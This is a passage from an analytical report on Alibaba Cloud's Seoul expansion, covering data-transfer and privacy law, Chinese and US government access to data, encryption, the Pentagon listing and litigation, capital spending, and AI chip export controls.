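Whether people abroad can view the data matters more to Alibaba Cloud's promise than where its buildings are. If Yoon used "transfer" in the legal sense, nobody abroad may look at a customer's personal data without consent. If he meant only copying, the promise doesn't cover remote viewing, which may be the most common way for people in another country to see the data. The company didn't say which he meant. Customers should ask where the engineers with access to their machines work, what those engineers can read, and whether customers can see a record of that access.

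The promise is also limited to data stored in the Seoul region. A cloud provider keeps other customer information, such as bills, login records and support messages, which it may store outside that region.

### Where a question to Qwen goes

Customers who use Alibaba's AI models may send data abroad without thinking of it as a transfer. The services announced for the third Seoul site don't include Model Studio, through which Alibaba Cloud sells access to its Qwen models. At the end of 2025, the company's documentation described an international version of Model Studio that stored data in Singapore and could run models in any country outside mainland China. Unless Alibaba Cloud has since added a version for Seoul, a request to Model Studio from a program running in Seoul leaves South Korea.

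Yoon's promise offers little protection in this case, because the customer's own program sends the data. A shop's refund agent, for example, might include the buyer's name, address and order history in its request to the model. The shop has to treat this as a transfer abroad, even if its database stays in Seoul. It could replace the name and address with a number before sending the request, and put them back when the answer arrives. This works well for a refund but less well for a contract or medical letter, where the text itself may identify someone.

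A shop that wants to keep the whole process in South Korea can run a downloaded Qwen model on a rented machine in Seoul. A smaller model may be good enough for refunds.

### The Chinese laws that critics cite

Critics of Chinese cloud providers usually start with China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request the help they need, and Article 10 lets them work inside and outside China. The law also requires the agencies to respect human rights and the lawful interests of individuals and organisations, but it gives companies no clear way to challenge a request in an independent court.

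China's Data Security Law of 2021 is more specific about data. Article 35 requires organisations and individuals to cooperate when the police or state security agencies need data to protect national security or investigate crimes. The agencies must follow what the law calls strict approval procedures. A company that refuses can be fined up to 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), a trivial sum for Alibaba. But Chinese authorities can put much more pressure on Alibaba in other ways. In 2021 the competition regulator fined the group 18.2 billion yuan in an unrelated case.

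Neither China's Data Security Law nor its National Intelligence Law makes clear whether a Chinese agency can demand data from a server in Seoul. The Data Security Law mainly governs the handling of data inside China. It also provides for liability when activities abroad harm China's national security or the rights of its citizens, but this is not a power to collect data from foreign servers. The National Intelligence Law sets no explicit territorial limit on the duty to cooperate, and critics read that duty as covering a Chinese company's work anywhere.

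Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, faced the same question in the United States. In 2018 its lawyers at the Chinese firm Zhong Lun argued that the intelligence law didn't reach its foreign subsidiaries or let the state order it to plant spying tools. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, objected that in China the law doesn't reliably limit what the government can demand of a company. Other specialists consider Article 7 a general statement of duty that matters less than critics claim. The two views partly agree, because if Clarke is right, the law's exact wording and territorial reach matter little.

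Whether anyone within the Chinese government's reach can open the data matters more than where it is stored. If staff in Hangzhou have administrator access to the Seoul systems, an official could pressure them there without sending South Korea a formal request. If only staff in Seoul have access and the systems stop headquarters from overriding them, a demand would be much harder to carry out in secret. Alibaba Cloud hasn't published enough about its internal access controls for outsiders to tell which is closer to the truth.

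There is little public evidence of demands for customers' data. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on accusations in a White House memo that Alibaba had given the Chinese military access to customer data, including internet addresses and payment records. The newspaper could not verify the accusations, and Alibaba called them nonsense. The memo did not show that anyone had taken data from Seoul.

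The company's answer in South Korea has been rather weak. Lim said in 2025 that it was difficult to comment specifically on China's data protection laws, but that the company complied with more than 150 standards worldwide. Meeting these standards may show that it manages passwords and server rooms well, but not how it would respond to a secret order from its own government. 한 reported that in 2026 Yoon called data sovereignty and compliance with South Korean rules core principles. It would be more useful for the company to commit to telling customers about any government request when the law allows it, and to publishing how many requests it receives.

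Alibaba Cloud might have to break South Korean law to obey a Chinese demand for personal data. The privacy act lets only public institutions give personal data to a foreign government to carry out a treaty, according to the Korea Legislation Research Institute's *Personal Information Protection Act*. A private company would need another ground, such as the consent of the people concerned, which an intelligence agency would be unlikely to seek. The risk of penalties in South Korea gives the company a reason to resist only if somebody might discover that it had handed over the data.

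### American providers have a similar problem

A foreign government can also demand data that customers keep with AWS, Microsoft or Google. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires providers under American jurisdiction to hand over data in their possession, custody or control in response to a valid legal demand, wherever they store it. Congress passed it while the Supreme Court was considering Microsoft's refusal to hand over emails stored in Ireland. Chinese law remains unclear on whether providers must hand over data stored abroad.

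The main difference between the United States and China is the checks on government power. American investigators normally need a warrant from a judge to read the contents of a customer's files, and providers can contest demands in public courts, as Microsoft did. American intelligence agencies have wider powers under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets them make American providers help collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate warrant for each person. South Koreans therefore have some reason to worry about American providers too, though an American company is far freer to resist its government than a Chinese one.

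Alibaba Cloud customers may be exposed to demands from both the Chinese and American governments. The CLOUD Act isn't limited to American companies, and an American court could decide that Alibaba's data centres in the United States give it jurisdiction over the company. The court would also have to find that Alibaba controls the data in Seoul. Customers who worry mainly about foreign governments would usually be better off with Naver Cloud or KT Cloud, provided that these companies don't rely on foreign staff or services to handle the data.

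### Encryption and who holds the key

Encryption makes data unreadable without a key, which is a long secret number. How much it protects a customer from its cloud provider depends mainly on where the customer keeps that key.

The simplest option is for the provider to encrypt the disks and manage the keys itself. This protects the data if somebody steals a disk, but not if a government orders the provider to hand it over, because the provider can decrypt it. Customers can also create and control keys in the provider's key management service, which lets them withdraw a key or see when a program uses it. But the service runs on the provider's equipment, so the customer has to trust that the provider can't extract the key or use it unnoticed.

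Customers can best protect their data by encrypting it before uploading it and keeping the key outside the cloud. A shop could encrypt its nightly backup in its own office and upload only the encrypted file. If Alibaba Cloud had to hand over that file, the recipient couldn't read it. Alibaba Cloud would still know when the shop made the backup and how large it was. The shop would also have to keep the key safe, because it couldn't read the backup without it.

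Encryption protects archives and backups very well, but it only partly protects most live systems, because they have to decrypt data in the server's memory to use it. For example, a normal database has to read the orders to find every unpaid one, and Qwen has to read a contract to summarise it. Somebody with enough control over the server could copy the decrypted data from memory. Some processors can encrypt memory while a program runs, which makes copying much harder, but customers then have to trust the processor and the software that checks it.

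Alibaba Cloud's *Security Compliance Practice Overview* advises customers to configure the company's security tools themselves. It also says they can download outside auditors' reports after signing a non-disclosure agreement. These reports may answer some of the questions about staff access, but customers can't share the answers publicly.

### AliExpress and DeepSeek

The PIPC's best-known decisions about Chinese companies concern ordinary privacy rules. In July 2024 it fined AliExpress, Alibaba Group's international shopping site, 1.978 billion won (about $1.3 million at the 2026 exchange rate used earlier) and added a penalty of 7.8 million won.

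AliExpress had passed South Korean shoppers' details to more than 180,000 sellers abroad so that they could send orders. The PIPC found that AliExpress hadn't properly told shoppers who would receive their data or obtained the consent the law required, and that its terms didn't require sellers to protect the data adequately. AliExpress had also made accounts hard to close, partly by showing the account deletion page in English. The regulator ordered it to fix these problems.

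AliExpress and Alibaba Cloud are separate businesses, and the case did not involve the Seoul data centres. It is still relevant to Alibaba Cloud's reputation because AliExpress, its sister company, failed to follow the transfer rules that Alibaba Cloud promises to respect. The case gives no evidence that Alibaba passed data to the Chinese government.

The case of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, is closer to what customers do with Qwen. DeepSeek stopped new downloads of its app in South Korea in February 2025, after the PIPC raised concerns. In April the regulator reported that the company had sent users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States without getting their consent or disclosing the transfers in its privacy policy. DeepSeek had also sent users' prompts to Volcano Engine, a cloud company owned by TikTok's parent, ByteDance.

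DeepSeek said it used Volcano Engine to improve security and the app's performance, and it stopped sending the typed text there in April. The PIPC recommended that DeepSeek delete the text already sent and put its transfers on a proper legal basis. It did not impose a fine at that stage, and downloads resumed a few days later. A shop that uses a Qwen model abroad is also sending what shoppers type into its chatbot to another country.

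Both cases depended on investigators establishing where the data went. This is easier when an app sends data to a known company than when a provider's engineer secretly reads a database. The decisions are therefore fairly good evidence that South Korea enforces its transfer rules, but less evidence that it could detect spying.

### Financial firms

Banks have to follow stricter rules than shops. Ko and colleagues explain that financial firms may not outsource the processing of customers' unique identification numbers abroad, even if they encrypt the numbers, which include resident registration and passport numbers. Using a cloud service generally counts as outsourcing. Accounts differ on personal credit information. Ko and colleagues write that firms can sometimes send it abroad under the general privacy rules, while Chung and colleagues describe a rule that cloud systems processing it must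 be in South Korea. Both can be right if the stricter rule applies only to cloud systems, and a bank planning to use Alibaba Cloud would be wise to follow that rule.

The second Seoul site matters more to banks than the third because, with only one site, they couldn't legally have kept a second copy of their customers' ID numbers with Alibaba Cloud.

A bank would have to consider more than whether its data is kept in Seoul. The financial sector's guide to cloud services, *금융분야 클라우드컴퓨팅서비스 이용 가이드* (2022), describes how firms should choose which work to move, rate its importance, assess the provider's safety and plan how to continue after a failure, though the details may have changed since then. The bank would also have to consider remote access, because an engineer in Hangzhou who can read ID numbers stored in Seoul might well be processing them abroad.

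### Public bodies and CSAP

Public bodies have used another certification to choose cloud services, the Cloud Security Assurance Program (CSAP). Since 2023 it has had three levels, depending on how sensitive the system is. The upper levels require a provider to keep public customers on physically separate equipment. The lowest lets the provider separate them from other customers by software, which made certification much easier for foreign providers. Microsoft, Google and AWS were all certified at this level between late 2024 and spring 2025.

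The lowest level is for systems that handle public information and no personal data, such as a website listing opening hours, so Alibaba Cloud could not host tax or health records even with this certification. The company had not announced an application by August 2026.

Even if Alibaba Cloud were certified, an official choosing between four certified foreign providers would have to justify picking the Chinese one, and few would want to explain that decision after a data leak. A lower price might not persuade them.

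### The Pentagon's list

On 8 June 2026, ten weeks before the third site opened, the US Defense Department added Alibaba to its list of companies it says support China's military. The list is named after Section 1260H of a 2021 defence law. Tang (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department*, that the update added 65 companies, including the search company Baidu and the carmaker BYD, and brought the list to 188.

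The Pentagon gave only brief reasons for listing Alibaba as a Chinese military company. It cited Alibaba's indirect affiliation with the agency that oversees China's state-owned companies, and its contributions to "military-civil fusion" through projects with China's industry ministry, according to Kobes, Townsend and colleagues (2026), in *Department of War Updates Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List*. Military-civil fusion is China's policy of using civilian companies' technology and research to strengthen its armed forces. O'Keeffe (2026), in *Pentagon accuses Alibaba, Baidu and BYD*, noted that the Pentagon could in theory use this policy to justify listing almost any Chinese company with a US presence. The listing is therefore weak evidence about what happens to customers' data in Seoul.

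The Pentagon's compiling of the list also showed signs of disorder. In February it posted a version that included Alibaba, then withdrew it within minutes. O'Keeffe reported that officials had objected to the removal of two Chinese memory-chip makers, partly because they feared it would help the two companies at the expense of American and South Korean competitors. The June version restored both and was otherwise much the same.

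The law firm Morrison Foerster pointed out in *DoD Expands the Section 1260H “Chinese Military Companies” List* (2026) that the listing doesn't by itself impose sanctions or stop anyone from doing business with Alibaba. A South Korean shop can keep renting Alibaba's servers. The main legal effects are on companies that work for the Pentagon.

| In force from | Restriction |
|---|---|
| 17 January 2026 | Contractors may not use listed companies' AI products in their work on Pentagon contracts without a waiver |
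| 30 June 2026 | The Pentagon may not sign, renew or extend purchase contracts with listed companies |
| 30 June 2027 | The ban extends to purchases from others that include listed companies' goods or services |

Sources differ on how far the 2027 ban will reach. WilmerHale, in *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026), reads the law as still allowing products that merely contain components from listed companies. In July, Kobes and colleagues considered it unclear how the rules would treat components and the parts inside them. Contractors who misjudge the ban's reach could face claims for defrauding the government.

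### What it means for South Korean suppliers

South Korea hosts American forces, and its shipyards repair US Navy ships, so the restrictions matter to some of Alibaba Cloud's potential customers. If a shipyard keeps its payroll in Alibaba's Seoul region, the 2027 ban probably wouldn't apply, because the repaired ship doesn't include a payroll service. If the yard also gives the Navy an online record of every repair and runs it on Alibaba Cloud, it is selling the Pentagon a service that includes Alibaba's, which looks much more like what the ban is meant to stop. The rules may settle cases between these two, but suppliers that need a year to move their systems can't wait until June 2027 to learn whether the ban applies to them.

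The AI ban may catch more companies by surprise, because it already applies and doesn't depend on where the model runs. If an engineer at the shipyard uses Qwen to draft a repair report for the Navy, the yard could be in breach even if the model runs on its own computer. The yard could also be in breach if it uses another company's agent without knowing that the agent contains Qwen. To get a waiver, it would have to show that it had no reasonable alternative and had dealt with the risks, which would be difficult with so many other models available.

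A large industrial group could separate its military work and keep using Alibaba Cloud for the rest, but many would probably find it simpler to avoid Alibaba altogether. Switching to Tencent Cloud wouldn't solve the problem, since the Pentagon put Tencent on the list in 2025. The small online shops and games companies that Alibaba Cloud mainly targets have little reason to worry about the bans unless they hope to sell to a military supplier.

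### Alibaba's lawsuit

Alibaba sued the Defense Department in federal court in San Jose, California, on 23 June. It argued that the decision to list it as a Chinese military company had "no basis in fact or law" and that none of its directors had any military affiliation. It said its products were for shops, logistics and business computing, not for weapons or intelligence, according to Daily Sabah's *Alibaba sues Pentagon over 'Chinese military company' designation* (2026). It also complained that the Pentagon hadn't followed a fair process and that the listing was reducing its support among American partners.

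The point about the directors addresses only part of the Pentagon's case, which is based on indirect affiliation and work with a ministry. A product made for business computing can also have military uses. But the Pentagon's published reasons are too short for outsiders to judge the projects it had in mind. WilmerHale noted in June that courts generally defer to the government on such decisions and that the Pentagon had so far defended its listings successfully.

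Alibaba has won a narrower dispute over another rule, which bars the Pentagon from contracts with companies whose lobbyists also work for a blacklisted company. Lobbying firms had to choose between Alibaba and military contractors, and they dropped Alibaba. Fortune (2026) reported that Judge Eumi K. Lee temporarily blocked the rule for Alibaba on 5 July. On 26 October she ordered the government to stop enforcing it in Alibaba's case, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Wins Ruling on Lobbying Ban Tied to US Blacklisting* (2026).

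The October ruling left Alibaba on the list and didn't affect the purchasing or AI bans, but the ruling makes it easier for the company to hire Washington lobbyists to argue for its removal. South Korean suppliers to the Pentagon still have to plan on the assumption that Alibaba will be on the list in June 2027.

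## The money and chips behind the expansion, 2025 to December 2026

In February 2025, four months before its cloud business opened the second Seoul site, Alibaba Group promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion at the time) on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. This was more than it had spent on such infrastructure in the previous ten years (饶, 2026, *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*). The plan covers sites in China and abroad, and Alibaba has not published how much will go to South Korea.

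The third Seoul site probably accounts for a tiny share of Alibaba's spending plan. Its capacity is undisclosed, but suppose it is a rented hall with 3 megawatts of power for servers. At 500 watts each, it would hold 6,000 ordinary servers. At $10,000 each, they would cost $60 million, or about 0.1% of the plan. Even ten such halls would use only about 1%, so the size of the plan doesn't indicate how much Alibaba has committed to South Korea.

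### How much of the plan Alibaba has spent

Progress on the plan has to be estimated from the whole group's capital spending, which is money spent on long-lasting assets such as servers and buildings. Most of this now goes to AI infrastructure. The 2026 figures below come from 李's *阿里Q2营收同比增9%略超预期，AI基础设施投入推高资本开支，自由现金流净流出扩大至447亿元* and Cailian Press's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026). The first 2025 figure is calculated from the reported 75% rise.

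| Quarter | 2025, billion yuan | 2026, billion yuan | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June | 38.7 | 67.7 | +75% |
| July to September | 31.5 | 50.5 | +60% |

These four quarters add up to about 188 billion yuan. If Alibaba spent 30 billion in each of the two quarters between them, close to its level in September 2025, the total for the year and a half would be about 248 billion, or 65% of the 380 billion yuan plan in half the planned time. At the average rate of the last two quarters in the table, Alibaba would complete the planned spending in spring 2027, about a year early.

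Alibaba's spending has grown faster than its computing capacity. The company attributed the increase in spending partly to higher prices for chip components and the timing of its purchases. It also bought more general-purpose processors (CPUs) because it expects AI agents to need them, since agents use databases and other programs as well as models. Some of the AI money therefore goes to the kind of server that a site like Seoul's probably holds.

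In November 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that demand for AI services was growing faster than the company could install servers, and suggested that spending could exceed the planned 380 billion yuan (Sun, 2025).

A year later, Wu seemed to say the opposite when he warned on the results call of 19 November 2026 that Alibaba might lower its long-term target for computing capacity and its overall investment plan. Sean (2026), in *Alibaba Cloud*, gave the target as 20 gigawatts, roughly 130 times the data centre capacity that KT runs in South Korea. But Wu also said that 2027 and the first half of 2028 would be Alibaba's heaviest period of investment. Both statements can be true if any cut mainly affects what Alibaba builds after mid-2028. Alibaba still looks very likely to spend more than 380 billion yuan by early 2028.

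### Seoul among the new sites of 2026

Most of the recent growth in Alibaba Cloud's network came in 2026. The company ended 2025 with 92 zones, according to Constellation Research's *Alibaba Cloud continues to surge in Q3* (2026), and had 104 when its third Seoul site opened.

Alibaba Cloud opened new regions in France, Amsterdam, Brazil and Johor in southern Malaysia, giving customers locations for their systems that they couldn't choose before. It also added a data centre to each of its existing regions in Seoul, Tokyo and Mexico. In November it opened a sixth Malaysian site, when it already had regions in Kuala Lumpur and Johor.

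Opening a new region is usually a bigger commitment than adding a data centre to an existing one. The provider needs local versions of its main services, network links to the rest of its cloud, and often a sales team and legal advice for a new country. Alibaba Cloud had all of these in Seoul by 2022. The third site mostly needed space, servers and connections to the first two, so it was probably one of the cheaper openings of the year.

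### The results published in November 2026

Alibaba's results for July to September 2026 are the first to include the third Seoul site, though only for its first six weeks. They don't give separate figures for South Korea. The main cloud figures are for AI Cloud and Compute Services, a division that combines Alibaba Cloud with the chip designer T-Head.

| | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
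|---|---|---|
| Division's revenue, billion yuan | 48.4 | 61.0 |
| AI-related products, billion yuan | 12.4 | 17.9 |
| Division's adjusted profit, billion yuan | 5.6 | 8.8 |
| Growth in sales to outside customers, on a year earlier | 45% | 64% |
| Group's free cash flow, billion yuan | −44.7 | −34.5 |

The division's revenue rose 53% from a year earlier. Sales to outside customers rose 64%, so sales to the rest of Alibaba grew more slowly. This is encouraging for the company because a cloud business can increase its revenue by selling to its own parent, even without more outside demand. Outside sales had grown 29% in the same quarter of 2025, according to the call transcript published by MarketBeat (2025), and 40% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Alibaba's letter to shareholders.

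Recurring sales to outside customers, mainly public cloud services and software renewals, reportedly rose 67%, so one-off equipment sales don't explain the acceleration. AI-related products brought in 29% of Alibaba Cloud's revenue.

The division's adjusted profit, which excludes interest, taxes and some other costs, more than doubled from a year earlier. It reached 14.5% of revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Alibaba Cloud Revenue Jumps 53% as Spending Deepens Cash Outflow* (2026).

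Alibaba's weak point is its cash flow. Its operations brought in 15.7 billion yuan in the quarter, 55% more than a year earlier, according to Yicai, but it spent more than three times as much on infrastructure. Free cash flow, roughly the cash from operations minus capital spending, was therefore an outflow of 34.5 billion yuan. That was smaller than the previous quarter's outflow but larger than the 21.8 billion yuan of a year earlier.

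Alibaba can afford this for some time. It had $69.9 billion in cash and liquid investments at the end of June, before subtracting its debts. The September quarter's outflow was about $5.1 billion, so the money would last more than three years at that rate, or about 20 months at twice that rate. In August it also raised 80 billion Hong Kong dollars (about $10 billion) by selling new shares, and promised to spend it all on AI. The amount raised roughly equals its capital spending from April to June. Wu expects free cash flow to turn positive in the second half of 2028.

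### Building before the customers arrive

Wu defends spending ahead of demand by arguing that a cloud company can't sell computing it doesn't have. The growth figures support this, and so do customers' payments. EconoTimes reported that larger prepayments from cloud customers offset part of the cash outflow. Customers who pay in advance probably expect capacity to be scarce, or at least want to be sure of getting it.

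In August Wu went further, saying that spending on AI computing would pay for itself within three years, and perhaps eventually within two and a half or even two, according to 雷达财经's *二季度少赚326亿，阿里“猛砸”677亿资本支出* (2026). That depends heavily on how much of the equipment customers use.

Suppose a server costs 300,000 yuan, lasts five years and earns 100,000 yuan a year after running costs when customers rent all of it. It recovers its purchase price in three years and earns another 200,000 yuan in the last two. If customers rent only 60% of it, it earns less than 60,000 yuan a year, because the rent on the building doesn't fall when the server is idle, and it doesn't recover its purchase price within five years. A price war or a much better chip in the third year would also reduce its earnings.

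Alibaba has not disclosed how full its servers are, so outsiders can't check Wu's claim. The division's rising profit suggests that the older servers are earning money. But accountants spread the cost of a server over several years, so the profit figures don't yet include most of the cost of the equipment bought in 2026.

The cloud division's profit also leaves out much of what Alibaba spends on AI. A separate division develops the Qwen models and runs the Qwen app. In the September quarter it lost 10.5 billion yuan on revenue of 4.4 billion, partly because answering users' questions takes so much computing. Together, the two divisions lost about 1.7 billion yuan, down from about 8.3 billion in the previous quarter. Some of the Qwen spending helps to sell cloud services, as it did with Univa and Gendive in South Korea, so the cloud division's profit alone makes the business look better than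 it is.

Investors have been sceptical. Alibaba missed analysts' forecasts for adjusted profit in the June quarter because of heavy capital spending, Reuters' *Alibaba profit falls 75% after ramping up AI infrastructure spending* (2026) reported, and its shares fell on each of the next two trading days. By the November results, the shares had lost nearly half their value since the start of the year, according to METROHK's *阿里半年收入增9%，盈利實質跌7%* (2026). Alibaba's shopping business is also in trouble, so the fall doesn't reflect AI spending alone.

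Toby Xu, the chief financial officer, sounded more cautious than Wu in November. Xu promised to invest prudently, raise the return on capital and make free cash flow positive as soon as possible, according to 信報's *9988業績丨阿里巴巴第二季經調整盈利增92%*.

Wu kept a target of more than $100 billion a year in outside cloud sales by 2030, with a profit margin of 20%. The division's September revenue, annualised, is about $36 billion, including sales to the rest of Alibaba. Even from that base, which is higher than outside sales alone, revenue would have to grow about 29% a year for four years. Wu expects growth of 30% to 45% in 2027, so the target is possible, but it leaves little room for a bad year.

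Building ahead of demand is fairly safe in Seoul. If Alibaba Cloud rents its space there, it can start with a few rows of servers and add more as customers arrive. The company can also reassign ordinary servers from one customer's online shop to another's game without much work. Misjudging demand for a large AI cluster would cost far more.

### What needs AI chips and what doesn't

Most of the services Alibaba Cloud announced for the third Seoul site don't need AI chips. Websites, databases, file storage and load balancers run on ordinary processors, so a shop with 18 virtual machines may never use an AI chip directly. When the shop's refund agent calls a model, the model runs on an AI chip, but that chip can be in another country.

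A company that wants to run the model itself needs at least enough chip memory to hold it. A model with 27 billion parameters needs 27 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, which fits on one modern AI chip. If 64 chips share the 2.4 terabytes of Qwen 3.8 Max equally, each has to hold 37.5 gigabytes of weights, plus the text of the conversations in progress. The chips also have to exchange data very quickly, because each computes only part of every answer.

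Traffic then determines how many copies of the model the provider needs. If one copy runs on 64 chips and can serve 500 customers at a time, serving 5,000 at once takes ten copies, or 640 chips. Training a large model takes far more chips, which is why developers want clusters like NHN Cloud's, which has 7,656 Nvidia chips.

Alibaba Cloud could therefore offer small Qwen models in Seoul with a modest number of AI chips, and all its other services there without any. A chip shortage does not prevent the company from opening a third data centre, but it could well prevent it from competing for the large AI contracts that account for much of the growth in South Korean cloud revenue.

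### American rules follow the owner

US export controls apply to Alibaba's data centres in South Korea. Since October 2023, sellers have needed an American licence to supply the most powerful AI chips to any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, even if the chips are going to another country. The rules also cover Nvidia chips made in Taiwan, because they depend on American technology. NHN Cloud and Naver Cloud can buy Nvidia's best chips for their South Korean sites without such a licence.

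Ordinary server processors generally fall below the limits in these rules. The rules are separate from the Pentagon's 1260H list and applied to Alibaba's foreign data centres long before the Pentagon listed the company.

In January 2026, the United States began reviewing sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. Sellers still need a licence, and the H200 is a generation older than the B200 chips that NHN Cloud uses.

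Renting chips has been the main way around the purchase rules. The 2023 controls covered the supply of chips but generally didn't stop a Chinese company from using them remotely in someone else's data centre. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asian data centres to access Nvidia chips. In principle, Alibaba could do the same in South Korea by renting from a local provider. But NHN Cloud has sold the outside capacity at its largest site for five years, so finding a large cluster there would be difficult.

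The US government tightened its export controls on computing power in autumn 2026. Wu told investors in November that the new rules would affect Alibaba's products and services in 2027 and made its supply of computing power uncertain. He gave this as a reason for expecting cloud growth of 30% to 45%, down from the latest figure of 53%. He also said that changes in government policy around the world would affect the company's long-term plans for data centres inside and outside China.

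Wu's remarks, as 饶 reported them, don't establish how the new rules treat South Korea. Their treatment of the country may matter little for the chips Alibaba buys, because the 2023 rule already covers its Seoul sites, but it could matter a great deal for the chips it rents. If the new rules restrict remote use by Chinese-owned companies, Alibaba would lose the easiest way to offer large models in Seoul without Chinese chips. If they only lower the limit on how powerful a chip Alibaba can buy without a licence, it could still rent chips but put less of its own equipment in Seoul.

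### T-Head's Zhenwu chips

Alibaba's long-term response is to design its own chips through its T-Head unit, which makes the Zhenwu series. In August, Alibaba Cloud began renting out machines that link 64 of its M890 chips. The company says they can run models with more than 2 trillion parameters, enough for its largest Qwen models. That would suggest the linked chips have enough memory and fast enough connections for a model of that size. To compare the machines with Nvidia's, buyers would also need to know how many customers each can serve at once and what each answer costs, which the parameter figure doesn't show.

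EconoTimes reported that more than 650 customers outside Alibaba, in over 20 industries, had used the Zhenwu chips through Alibaba Cloud. This is good evidence that the chips work for a range of tasks, but the total could count a customer that briefly tried one chip the same as one that rents thousands. Alibaba did not say with that figure how many chips were in use or which countries the customers were in.

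T-Head presented its next chip, the V900, at Alibaba's cloud conference in September 2026 and plans to release it commercially in the first quarter of 2027. Yicai reported that Alibaba plans to launch its next large machine, which will use the V900, in the same quarter. A launch in early 2027 would not end the shortage immediately, because Wu expects the supply of T-Head chips to keep growing through 2027 and 2028.

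T-Head designs chips but depends on other companies to manufacture them. US rules restrict China's access to advanced chip factories abroad, to the machines for equipping its own, and to the fast memory that AI chips need. Every Chinese chip designer competes for the same limited capacity. Wu's forecast of positive cash flow in late 2028 relies on T-Head's supply growing as planned, so a delay would hurt Alibaba's finances and its ability to offer AI computing.

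Alibaba has not announced any Zhenwu machines for Seoul. Strong demand in China gives it good reason to install new ones there first. The 64-chip machines in Inner Mongolia are of little use to most South Korean customers, because the international version of Model Studio runs its models outside mainland China.

Exporting the chips would bring legal problems too. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that companies anywhere could break American rules by using advanced AI chips from China, because the chips' makers had probably used American technology without permission. It named three Huawei chips but none of T-Head's. A South Korean company that depends on American customers or suppliers would probably want legal advice before using Zhenwu chips in Seoul.
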